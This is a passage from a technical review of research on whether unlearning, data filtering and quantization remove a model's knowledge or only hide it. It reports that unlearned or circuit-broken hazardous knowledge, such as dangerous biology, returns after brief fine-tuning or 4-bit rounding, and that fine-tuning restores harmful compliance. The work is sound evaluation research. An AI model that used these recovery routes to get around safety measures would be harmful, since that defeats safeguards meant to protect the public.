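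Comparing unlearning methods by how much scores rise after retraining can mislead, because a model that forgot less at the start has less to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning. In this comparison, adding the paper's technique still lowered accuracy on held-out facts after retraining.

### Identical answers, different relearning speeds

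Unlearning usually aims to make a model answer as if it had never encountered the unwanted material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) found that a model can do this almost perfectly and still retain knowledge of the material.

Researchers trained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then used distillation, training the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model.

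All three models now gave nearly the same predictions. But over 500 steps of training on Korean, the bilingual model quickly relearned the language, while the model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only one. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills. The bilingual model relearned faster at every learning rate tested, so a poor choice of rate doesn't explain the difference. Relearning speed can therefore show whether a skill is suppressed or missing when the models' answers look the same.

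Distilling an unlearned model into a network with random weights made relearning much slower, sometimes nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights before repairing it by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) · weight + α · β · noise

The setting α controls how much of the old weight remains, and β scales the random noise. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.212. Larger values of α slowed relearning but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the UNDO model resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and training it took 60% to 80% as much compute.

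Ordinary post-training changes a model much less than this, by only 1.6% in the earlier comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct version. Most pretrained knowledge therefore plausibly survives post-training, although a small change to the weights that a particular skill depends on could still destroy that skill.

### Models that never read the material

Filtered models provide a comparison for unlearned models because they lacked the knowledge from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford collaborated on the project.

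One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the two main filtered models, the researchers removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which was 8.42% of the documents. They applied the same filter to the final stage of training for the "strong filter" model. For the "weak filter" model, they used a classifier to check the documents flagged in that stage and kept those it passed.

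| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, each answer rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score about 25% on these tests. The filtered models did no better than chance, or barely better, on the test that rates each answer separately, which makes it harder to find the right answer by comparing the options.

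O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the missing subject. Every model improved, but the filtered ones finished below the unfiltered one. The paper gives the final scores only in graphs, but EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project, describes the filtered models as "noticeably worse". The researchers had also used circuit breaking, the technique behind the stronger password locks, to suppress the same knowledge in the unfiltered model. That model returned to the unfiltered level after only a little fine-tuning.

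The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes filtering as over ten times more effective than defenses added after training. The figure refers to how much fine-tuning the models withstood, not to their scores. The fine-tuning text was less than 0.06% of the amount used in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how much more fine-tuning would have closed the gap.

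The filtered models' gains are not evidence of hidden knowledge, because the test questions came from the same body of papers as the training text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles was a cleaner comparison, because the articles could not teach the missing biology. It quickly restored the circuit-broken model's knowledge but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

Filtering is unlikely to have slowed relearning by damaging the models' ability to learn. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. When the researchers trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points on biology. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model gained 9.7 points and the weak-filter model gained 7.6. The filtered models could also answer biology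 questions nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt contained the relevant abstract.

This is only a partial version of the plasticity test described earlier, because the filter also removed a good deal of ordinary biology. The models may have learned slowly partly because they lacked that background knowledge.

### What relearning cost can show

The earlier test for a lost capability, which retrains the model alongside a similar one that never had the skill, can be expressed as a ratio. Both models train until they reach the same score:

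relative relearning cost = training needed by the tested model ÷ training needed by a similar model that never had the knowledge

If the tested model needs 50 examples and the other needs 5,000, the ratio is 0.01, which suggests that the knowledge was suppressed, while a ratio close to 1 suggests that it was lost. The evaluator should tune the learning rate for each model before comparing them. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to suppress knowledge during pretraining, uses a similar measure and tunes the learning rate first.

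Low plasticity can distort this ratio. Suppose a healthy model could recover a hidden skill from 50 examples, but the tested model needs 100 times as many examples as a healthy model to learn anything. It would need 5,000 examples to recover the skill, as many as a healthy model would need to learn it from scratch. The plasticity test would detect this, because the tested model would also need 100 times as many examples to learn an unrelated task. In a held-out-fact test, the evaluator should also check whether the model learned the facts it was trained on. If it didn't, its failure on the held-out facts is weak evidence that it lacks them.

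Unlearning can also damage a model so badly that fine-tuning recovers almost nothing. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose general performance had collapsed regained at most 1.2 points on the unlearned material. Retraining a collapsed version of Zephyr-7B raised its score on that material by 16.5 points, but its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%, so the retraining had partly repaired the whole model. Without a test of general performance, an evaluator could mistake the 16.5-point gain for recovery of the unlearned knowledge specifically.

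Missing knowledge alone should not make a model slower to relearn than one that never had the knowledge, so a ratio above 1 needs another explanation. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned a category with generators retrained without it. After a short relearning run on handwritten digits, the unlearned models regained less than a third as much of the category as the retrained model learned. On celebrity faces, they regained 1.3 to 1.5 times as much. The digit models had become resistant to relearning, so their slow recovery doesn't prove that the category was gone.

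Changing a model's weights can affect how fast it relearns, even if every answer stays the same. Suppose part of a network multiplies two weights, a and b. The pairs (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both give 6, but a small gradient step changes the product by an amount proportional to a² + b². That sum is 13 for the first pair and about 400 for the second, so a learning rate that suits one may be far too high or low for the other.

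*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an output-preserving change to the attention weights of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. In those runs, the altered model relearned more slowly than the filtered one, although it still had the knowledge. This is a reason for caution about inferring missing knowledge from slow relearning. It is not evidence that filtering failed to keep the knowledge out, because the original models shared the same architecture and training settings and did not have this change.

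Fast learning can also be misleading if the missing knowledge is easy to acquire. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtered models with 8 million and 35 million parameters, trained on protein sequences, had caught up with unfiltered ones by the first test during fine-tuning. An evaluator who saw only this might wrongly conclude that the filtered models had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

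Filtering also seems to work less well for general behaviors than for precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its training data. Fine-tuning made it comply with harmful requests almost as readily as an unfiltered model. They suggest that such behavior requires little specific knowledge, so a model can learn it quickly even if its pretraining data contained few examples.

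## Models at four bits and below: how much retraining restores

Developers use filtering and unlearning to remove specific knowledge, but quantization slightly changes nearly every weight, so it can harm any skill. An evaluator who fine-tunes a quantized model needs to know both whether training can restore what the rounding removed and whether the model can still learn a new task. A model may learn new material easily without recovering what it lost.

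At four bits, a few minutes of training restored most or all of the lost math score in most of the models researchers tested. At two bits, training has restored between about a fifth and more than nine-tenths of the loss, depending on the method and the skill. The best evidence that rounding can destroy knowledge outright comes from very small models that researchers deliberately overfilled with facts.

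### How gradients get past a rounded weight

Researchers have several ways to train a model even though small gradient steps disappear when its weights round back to the grid.

QLoRA keeps the rounded weights fixed and trains only a 16-bit LoRA correction, which is possible because computing gradients through the fixed weights requires only their values. If a developer later merges the correction into the model to make it run faster, the sum of a 4-bit weight and a 16-bit correction usually falls between two grid points, so the developer has to round again and loses part of what training added. *LoTA-QAF* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a correction made of whole grid steps, which can move a weight one step up, one step down or not at all. An evaluator doesn't need to merge them and can keep the 16-bit correction separate.

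Another option is to train only the few precise numbers that belong to the quantized format itself. On a simple grid, the computer stores each weight as a whole number and multiplies it by a step size that a group of weights shares. With a step of 0.1, the whole numbers 7, −2 and 1 give weights of 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1. Training the step can only scale all the weights in the group by the same factor, so raising it to 0.11 changes them to 0.77, −0.22 and 0.11.

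In *Beyond 4 Bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a codebook, a table of ready-made groups of weights. One format they tested stores every eight weights as a 16-bit index into a table of 65,536 entries, or two bits per weight. Their recovery training adjusts the entries but never changes which entry a group uses.

Quantization-aware training can change every weight independently. The program keeps a precise copy of each weight, rounds it to compute the model's predictions, and then applies the gradient step to the precise copy. The ordinary rules of calculus give:

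gradient for precise weight = gradient for rounded weight × slope of the rounding function

A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero there and no gradient passes through it. The straight-through estimator replaces that slope with 1, as if the rounding had not happened. Small updates can then add up in the precise copy of a weight until the rounded weight changes. For example, if the grid has a spacing of 0.1, the precise copy starts at 0.70, and each training step lowers it by 0.002, then after 26 steps it reaches 0.648 and the rounded weight drops from 0.7 to 0.6.

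Full quantization-aware training takes a lot of memory. For Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, Sukthanker and colleagues estimate that it needs about 54 GB, compared with 9 GB for training only the codebook of a 2-bit version.

### What a low-rank correction can cancel

The rounding error in a layer is a table of numbers as large as the layer itself. To cancel it exactly, a LoRA correction would have to equal that table with every sign reversed. Suppose rounding shifts the four weights of a tiny layer by these amounts:

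| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Output 2 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

In a rank-1 correction, every row is a multiple of the same row. The two rows above are not multiples of each other, so no rank-1 correction can cancel all four errors.

The same limit applies to large layers. If a square layer has n rows and its rounding errors are independent and similar in size, the theory of random matrices implies that a correction of rank r can remove at most about this share of the total squared error:

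removable share ≈ 4r ÷ n

For a layer with 4,096 rows and a correction of rank 32, that is about 3%. LoRA therefore cannot restore the original weights.

However, recovery training only has to restore the model's answers, which can take much less. Suppose the two inputs to the tiny layer are always equal. Inputs of 1 and 1 then produce output errors of 0.05 and 0.01. A correction with the rows (−0.05, 0) and (−0.01, 0) has rank 1 and cancels both errors. The more regular the inputs to a real layer are, the more of the harm a low-rank correction can undo, though how much it undoes in practice has to be tested.

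### Four bits: a few hundred training pairs

In *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Meta's post-trained Llama models to four bits, then tried to restore the models' math skills. They used two common rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. AWQ rescales weights before rounding to protect the ones that matter most to the output.

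The researchers first used QLoRA to teach the quantized models a fixed, step-by-step layout. They then trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 545 pairs of answers, each with a correct answer from the full-precision model and a wrong one from a quantized model. DPO makes the correct answer in each pair more likely relative to the wrong one. This took two to four minutes on four GPUs.

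Retraining raised the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.2-3B, quantized with GPTQ, from 31.6% to 38.2%. The full-precision model had scored 40.2%, so the recovery fraction is (38.2 − 31.6) ÷ (40.2 − 31.6), or about 0.77. But the 40.2% was measured before the layout training, and the quantized model's 31.6% was measured after it. The full-precision model scored 37.4% after the same layout training, which would make the fraction 1.14. With only 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the experiment can't distinguish a 77% recovery from a complete one.

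Both fractions also compare a model trained on the 545 pairs with one that was not. Li and colleagues report no full-precision model with the same restoration training, so some of the gain may be ordinary improvement at math. A longer version of *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, from May 2025, also lacks this comparison, but it covers seven models and makes the problem easier to see. The researchers cut off each failed solution at its first mistake and had a much larger model complete it correctly. They needed as few as 332 pairs, and they removed problems that also appeared in the test. The table shows MATH-500 scores under GPTQ. The full-precision models had received only the layout training.

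| Model | Full precision | 4-bit, before | 4-bit, after | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.0 | 15.4 | 18.2 | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4 | 26.4 | 33.0 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4 | 33.6 | 36.0 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 8.4 | about 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.2 | 21.8 | 25.2 | loss too small |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.0 | 31.2 | 40.6 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 41.6 | 46.0 | no loss |

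Qwen2.5-7B lost nothing to rounding on this test, yet training on the pairs raised its score by 4.4 points. The training evidently did more than repair damage, and the full-precision models might have gained as much from it. The table is therefore stronger evidence that 4-bit, post-trained models still improve with training than that they regained exactly what they had lost to rounding.

The form of the training answers mattered a great deal. With the same number of pairs and the same settings, Llama-3.2-3B under GPTQ rose from 26.4% to 33.0% when the correct answers picked up from its first mistake, but fell to 15.0% when they were complete model solutions to the problems it had failed. Random math problems with complete solutions gave 31.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing problems the model had failed. An evaluator who had tried only complete solutions to the failed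 problems might have concluded that quantization had left the model unable to benefit from further training.

Qwen2.5-0.5B is the one clear failure. Rounding halved its math score, and training restored none of the loss. Training did recover about half of a small loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so a general inability to learn is less likely. The math skill may have been gone, or the model may have needed different examples. Small models also have more to recover. On the full MATH test, GPTQ cut the score of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 24.0% to 7.2% and that of the 7-billion-parameter version only from 72.5% to 69.6%.

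### Two bits: how the rounding is done

Below four bits, simple rounding does far more harm. Sukthanker and colleagues compared ways of rounding three models without recovery training. The first number in each cell is the average over seven question-answering tests, most of them multiple choice. The second is the average over two tests in which the model must write a math solution or a program.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, simple grid | 2 bits, simple grid | 2 bits, codebook |
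|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.0 / 73.2 | 69.3 / 65.8 | 29.3 / 0 | 63.3 / 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 / 42.9 | 71.8 / 38.0 | 29.0 / 0 | 65.1 / 9.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.6 / 61.8 | 70.3 / 66.2 | 29.4 / 0 | 66.0 / 54.0 |

Random guessing would score about 29 on these question-answering tests. At the same two bits per weight, or slightly more, a codebook kept about 90% of the question-answering score. A codebook can match patterns across groups of weights, whereas a simple grid treats each weight separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best possible weight-by-weight rounding had a squared error of 0.118 times the squared size of the weights, compared with 0.080 for a codebook that encodes eight weights at a time. An evaluator can therefore infer little about the damage to a model from the number of bits alone.

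Models can still work even on the simple 2-bit grid if their weights are trained for it. EfficientQAT trains the weights one block of layers at a time with simulated rounding, then trains the scales of the whole model. With a simple grid, Phi-4-mini scored 57.3 on question answering, Llama-3.1-8B 62.4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B 69.0. These results show that the collapse came from the choice of rounded values, and that four possible values per weight were enough for much better performance. They don't show recovery from the collapsed models, because EfficientQAT starts from the original weights.

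Sukthanker and colleagues restored less by training only the codebook, using distillation from the original model. In their recommended setup, Phi-4-mini rose from 61.8 to 63.8 on question answering, a recovery fraction of 0.22. Written answers improved more in a version they had rounded using reasoning text to judge which errors mattered. Its math score rose from 54.1 to 62.5 and its programming score from 20.7 to 36.6, together about a third of the loss. Fuller training could restore at least this much, because here each group of weights had to keep its codebook entry.

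The best data for recovery training depended on the data used to guide the rounding. Written answers were better after recovery training on math if the researchers had used web text to guide the rounding, and after recovery training on web text if they had used math. This pattern appeared in three models, including one they had set aside to check the prediction.

Some of the apparent loss was reversed without training. On hard MATH-500 problems, a 2-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B often got stuck repeating itself and scored 40.5%, compared with 72.1% for the original. A penalty on repeated words raised the 2-bit model's score to 63.4% and the original's to 77.1%. This shrank the gap from 31.6 points to 13.7, so more than half of the apparent loss in math ability was a failure to finish the answer properly.

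### A low-rank repair at two bits

In *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) tested how much a rank-32 LoRA correction can restore. They rounded the "gate" and "up" layers of Qwen3-4B, which hold a little under half of its parameters, to two bits and left the rest at 16 bits. They then trained LoRA corrections on the rounded layers by distillation, using 10,000 passages that the original model had generated.

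Rounding lowered the MMLU score from 68.3% to 24.5%, no better than guessing. Training raised it to 60.5%, a recovery fraction of 0.82. The fraction was between 0.80 and 0.95 on nine of the 12 tests. Recovery was weakest on a short version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The score there fell from 56.3% to 1.5% and rose only to 27.8% after training, a fraction of 0.48. Training on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples instead of the generated text gave a fraction of 0.55.

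If an independent-error estimate like the one above applies to these layers, a rank-32 correction could have cancelled only a few percent of the squared rounding error. Most of the lost score still came back, so the repair must have worked mainly by restoring outputs. The MMLU result also resembles recovery on held-out facts. Ten thousand passages of miscellaneous text are unlikely to have taught the model the answers to thousands of exam questions, so most of that knowledge had probably survived in the weights. This evidence is weaker than that from the unlearning experiments, because distillation passes on the original model's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the text alone.

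The result again depended on details of the method. Corrections worked better on the rounded layers than elsewhere. An initialization that Das and colleagues had used successfully before made training less stable here because it took its starting values from the damaged weights.

### New tasks at four, three and two bits

Chen and colleagues tested recovery and new learning on Llama 3.3 70B at three levels of precision. To test recovery, they fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and measured its score on MMLU, where the 16-bit model scored 82.2%. To test new learning, they fine-tuned it separately on GSM8K, on writing SQL database queries, and on ViGGO, a dataset about video games. The table gives percentages for GPTQ with a 16-bit LoRA correction.

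| Bits | MMLU after rounding | MMLU after training | GSM8K | SQL | ViGGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 90.1 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| 3 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 88.2 | 80.2 | 88.1 |
| 2 | 41.5 | 56.2 | 67.5 | 72.7 | 79.4 |

The 3-bit model had lost about three points on MMLU, and one round of general training on Alpaca restored essentially none of them. The Alpaca examples may have been the wrong data for MMLU. The model still finished within three points of the 4-bit model on all three tasks, so it could evidently still be a useful starting point for fine-tuning.

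At two bits, training restored 14.7 of the 40.7 lost MMLU points, or 0.36 of the loss. Chen and colleagues' own method, which uses whole grid steps, restored 0.38. The 2-bit model also ended 10 to 23 points below the 4-bit one on the three tasks. Lower plasticity might explain the gap, but so might a weaker starting point, since the 2-bit model had lost half its general knowledge.

The experiment did not include a 16-bit model fine-tuned on these tasks, so the 4-bit row is the closest available substitute for an undamaged baseline. It also has no scores from before fine-tuning, because the grading program could read only answers in the trained format. GSM8K was surely not new to a 70-billion-parameter model, so part of its score reflects a skill it already had. With those reservations, the results agree with QLoRA, which matched the performance of 16-bit fine-tuning using 4-bit models. They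 do not support the idea that rounding to four or even three bits makes a large model unable to learn.

### Counting the facts in small models

Benchmark scores don't reveal how much a model knows in total. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, measured this in bits. They trained models with 2.5 to 50 million parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Since they had generated the facts at random, they knew how much information each one contained:

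bits learned = log₂(number of possible answers) − loss in bits

A birth month has 12 possible values, or about 3.58 bits. A model that gives the correct month a probability of one-half has a loss of 1 bit and has learned 2.58 bits. Adding this up over all the names and attributes and dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity:

capacity = people × (bits learned about the name + bits learned about the attributes) ÷ parameters

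The 25-million-parameter model was trained on facts about 1.12 million people, with each person's facts repeated 1,000 times. The data contained 2.25 bits per parameter, but even the 16-bit version could store only about 1.72. The table compares how many bits per parameter the 16-bit and low-bit versions stored. "Ternary" means that most weights can take only three values.

| Precision | Rounded after training | Trained with rounding, standard schedule | Trained with rounding, short cooldown |
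|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.67–1.71 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.12–0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Rounding the finished model to four bits removed about 90% or more of its measured knowledge with all four methods tested. Quantization-aware training at the same precision kept more than half. A 4-bit model of this size can therefore hold far more facts than remain after rounding a 16-bit model. Theoretical storage limits don't explain the ternary results either, since a ternary weight can hold up to log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits and the best ternary average in the table is 0.41.

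Paudel and Sheshappanavar count negative totals as zero, so a score of 0 means the rounded model's predictions were on balance no better than guessing. A few very confident errors could outweigh facts that had survived, so the zeros don't prove that every fact was lost.

In the most direct test of retraining, researchers took a 16-bit model that stored 1.68 bits of knowledge per parameter and continued training it with ternary rounding and a straight-through estimator. About 90% of the stored knowledge disappeared within 25 passes over the facts. Two such runs eventually reached 0.40 and 0.37 bits per parameter, the same level as ternary models trained on the facts from scratch, so having previously stored most of the facts gave no lasting advantage. This looks like lost capability, although the final scores don't show whether the retrained models reached that level faster.

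The model retained more of its capabilities when the researchers lowered precision in stages, from 16 bits to eight, then four, then ternary (three values per weight), and it outperformed a model trained from scratch. The abrupt jump to ternary weights had therefore caused part of the earlier loss in capability.

The measured capacity of ternary models trained on the standard schedule also fell late in training, from between 0.35 and 0.40 to about 0.16. This collapse occurred when the learning rate spent a long time between roughly 0.0001 and 0.0002, and a schedule that passed through this range quickly avoided it. The researchers then trained three collapsed models for 250 passes at a safe learning rate. These models averaged only 0.13 to 0.16 toward the end, while a new model given the same training reached 0.27.

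The collapsed models had changed in only one respect, although the collapse looks like the low plasticity that the suspicion predicts. They became extremely confident in wrong answers about the birth month, which was random and so impossible to predict, instead of spreading their guesses evenly. In one model, this made the loss on the month about 9.5 bits per person higher than guessing would have. The models still predicted names, cities and birth years about as well as before, so an evaluator who looked only at the total loss would have mistaken this one error for general forgetting. Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that it is unsettled how much of the collapse is lost knowledge.

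These figures are a poor guide to commercial models, because the largest model tested had only 50 million parameters and the researchers trained every model on more information than it could store. When the 25-million-parameter ternary model had a third as many people to learn, it kept 49% of its 16-bit counterpart's capacity on the standard schedule, compared with 9% when full. Models with spare room evidently lose much less capacity at low precision.

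The 3-bit result also conflicts with results from larger models. Paudel and Sheshappanavar cite Catalan-Tatjer and others (2026), who used GPTQ to produce 3-bit models that were usable on ordinary language benchmarks. From this, Paudel and Sheshappanavar infer that three-bit models lose factual capacity rather than general language ability. But MMLU is largely a test of knowledge, and the 3-bit Llama 3.3 70B scored 79.1% on it straight after GPTQ. The capacity experiment is best read as showing what can happen when a model has no spare capacity.

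### Longer training and larger rounding errors

In the OLMo-1B experiments, longer pretraining made the model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Rounding the weights is such a change, so it should also harm longer-trained models more. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) reported that the harm from rounding a finished model grew with the amount of text it had been trained on.

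As with OLMo-1B, a falling learning rate may cause part of the effect. Catalan-Tatjer and others linked falling rates to rounding error, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that this link appeared even while the model's predictions at full precision kept improving. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore pick one that rounds badly. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also cite Watts and others (2026), who found that a shorter final phase or a higher peak learning rate left models less affected by both later fine-tuning and 4-bit rounding. This supports a common cause for the two kinds of damage.

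In *Linger and Lose*, the schedule mattered more at lower precision. Replacing the standard gradual decline with a short cooldown at the end reduced the 25-million-parameter model's capacity by 4% at 16 bits, but raised it by 23% at four bits, 63% at three bits and 166% with ternary weights. All these findings concern the harm from low precision. They don't establish that a longer-trained model is harder to repair after rounding, and a model that loses more may have more to regain.

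### Reinforcement learning on rounded weights

Quantization may even help reinforcement learning. *QeRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on 4-bit models, reports that quantization noise can raise entropy and so lead a model to explore more varied answers. The over-tuned checkpoints, by contrast, had too little entropy.

The benefit depends on the model still succeeding occasionally. The models that Sukthanker and colleagues rounded to two bits on a simple grid solved no math or programming problems, so they would need supervised fine-tuning or distillation first, like some of the password-locked models.

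## R1-1776 and unlearned models: fine-tuning changes that quantization reverses

In the experiments on quantized models so far, training came after quantization. Developers also fine-tune models at 16 bits and then quantize them for use. Quantization can undo much of what the fine-tuning achieved, so an evaluator who tests only the quantized copy may conclude that the fine-tuning failed.

### Ten censored topics in an 8-bit copy

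DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refuses many questions that are politically sensitive in China. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version it had fine-tuned to answer them. Perplexity's download page, *R1 1776*, lists 671 billion parameters stored in BF16, a 16-bit format. Perplexity also published a 70-billion-parameter version built on Meta's Llama. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* reports that this smaller model scored 0.2 on the company's own censorship test, compared with 80.53 for DeepSeek's model of the same size. Their scores on the math test MATH-500 were nearly the same, at 94.8 and 94.5.

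Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested the 70-billion-parameter version with a method that doesn't need a ready-made list of sensitive topics:

1. They wrote the first words of the model's reasoning for it, such as a claim to remember which topics it should avoid, and let the model continue the list.
2. For each new topic, the model wrote six requests for help and then tried to answer them. A topic counted as refused if the model declined at least half the time.
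3. Refused topics became the starting points for further lists, and a language model grouped similar ones into clusters.

The researchers compared the 16-bit model with a copy rounded to 8-bit integers. The 8-bit copy refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, none of which the 16-bit model refused. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model described the protests, while the 8-bit copy immediately broke off its reasoning and declined to answer. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B did not refuse these political topics, so the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training rather than from rounding alone.

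The difference between counts of ten and zero may exaggerate the change, because a topic would cross the threshold if the model went from declining 40% of requests on it to declining 60%. Rager and colleagues don't give refusal rates for each topic at the two precisions, and they didn't test the 671-billion-parameter model.

The problem reached users of Perplexity's own online service, where Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the unquantized model but deployed a quantized one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), which tested the free version of R1-1776 before the fix, found that it handled most contentious topics with more nuance in English, but that its answers in Chinese were largely unaltered. Quantization could explain this, but so could fine-tuning that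 had worked less well in Chinese.

### What rounding does to a small update

The AI researcher Sam Marks drew attention to the finding in a forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*. He called it a reasonable guess that the mechanism the model had learned for not refusing was "brittle enough that numerical error from quantization broke it". Neither Marks nor Rager and colleagues tested this.

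A comment under the post suggests that if fine-tuning moved the weights only slightly compared with the grid step, rounding would return them to their old values. With a grid spacing of 0.1, a weight that fine-tuning moves from 0.20 to 0.23 rounds back to 0.2, and the update disappears. A weight that moves to 0.26 rounds to 0.3, so its update grows from 0.06 to 0.1. Quantization is therefore more likely to reverse fine-tuning that makes small changes to many weights than fine-tuning that makes large changes to a few.

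The starting position matters too. A weight that moves from 0.24 to 0.26 crosses the boundary at 0.25, although it has moved by only 0.02. If the original weights lie at random positions between grid points, the chance that an update smaller than one step changes the rounded value is:

chance of a change = size of update ÷ grid step

An update of 0.03 on the 0.1 grid has a 30% chance of changing the rounded weight, which then moves by a full 0.1. The average movement over many weights is still 0.03, but rounding replaces many small, precise changes with fewer, larger, scattered ones. The smaller the updates are compared with the grid step, the noisier the result. If the original weights lie exactly on the grid, rounding erases every update smaller than half a step.

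Someone also pointed out in the comments under the post that DeepSeek trained R1 in FP8, an 8-bit format, so quantizing might partly return the model to its original state. That could matter for the 671-billion-parameter model, but Rager and colleagues tested a model built on Llama.

A simple way to test Marks's guess against the step-size explanation would be to compare the rounded weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the model before fine-tuning. The two sets should nearly match if rounding simply erases the update, but they could still differ considerably if numerical error breaks a delicate mechanism. Nobody in these discussions of R1-1776 reports having made this comparison.

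### Unlearned text returns at four bits

Machine unlearning provides stronger evidence. The relearning experiments described earlier showed that much of the unwanted knowledge stays in the weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered this knowledge without any training by rounding the unlearned models to four bits (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*).

The researchers tested six unlearning methods on two collections of text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The six are versions of two basic methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as a set of rejected answers. They ran each basic method alone and with each of two safeguards for other knowledge: further training on text the model should remember, and a penalty for changing its predictions on that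 text.

The table shows how closely the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not tested | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
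| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO, training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Averaged over the methods with safeguards, the models showed 21% of the "forgotten" knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Gradient ascent alone had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep, so the method only seems to withstand rounding. The control, a model retrained without the novels, did not score higher after rounding, so rounding had uncovered knowledge in the unlearned models rather than created it.

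Rounding also harms the original model, so the fairest measure compares the effect of fine-tuning before and after rounding:

surviving share = difference between the rounded models ÷ difference between the unrounded models

For gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, the share is (85.3 − 75.6) ÷ (99.8 − 13.0), or 0.11, at four bits and almost exactly 1 at eight bits.

The result also depends on the test. For gradient ascent with training on other text, the surviving share is 0.68 in the table but only 0.05 on Zhang and colleagues' questions about the novels. On those questions, rounding raised the unlearned model's score from 2.9 to 33.7, close to the original model's 36.8 after rounding.

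On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ, which round more carefully, brought back about as much knowledge as rounding to the nearest value did.

### How small the updates are

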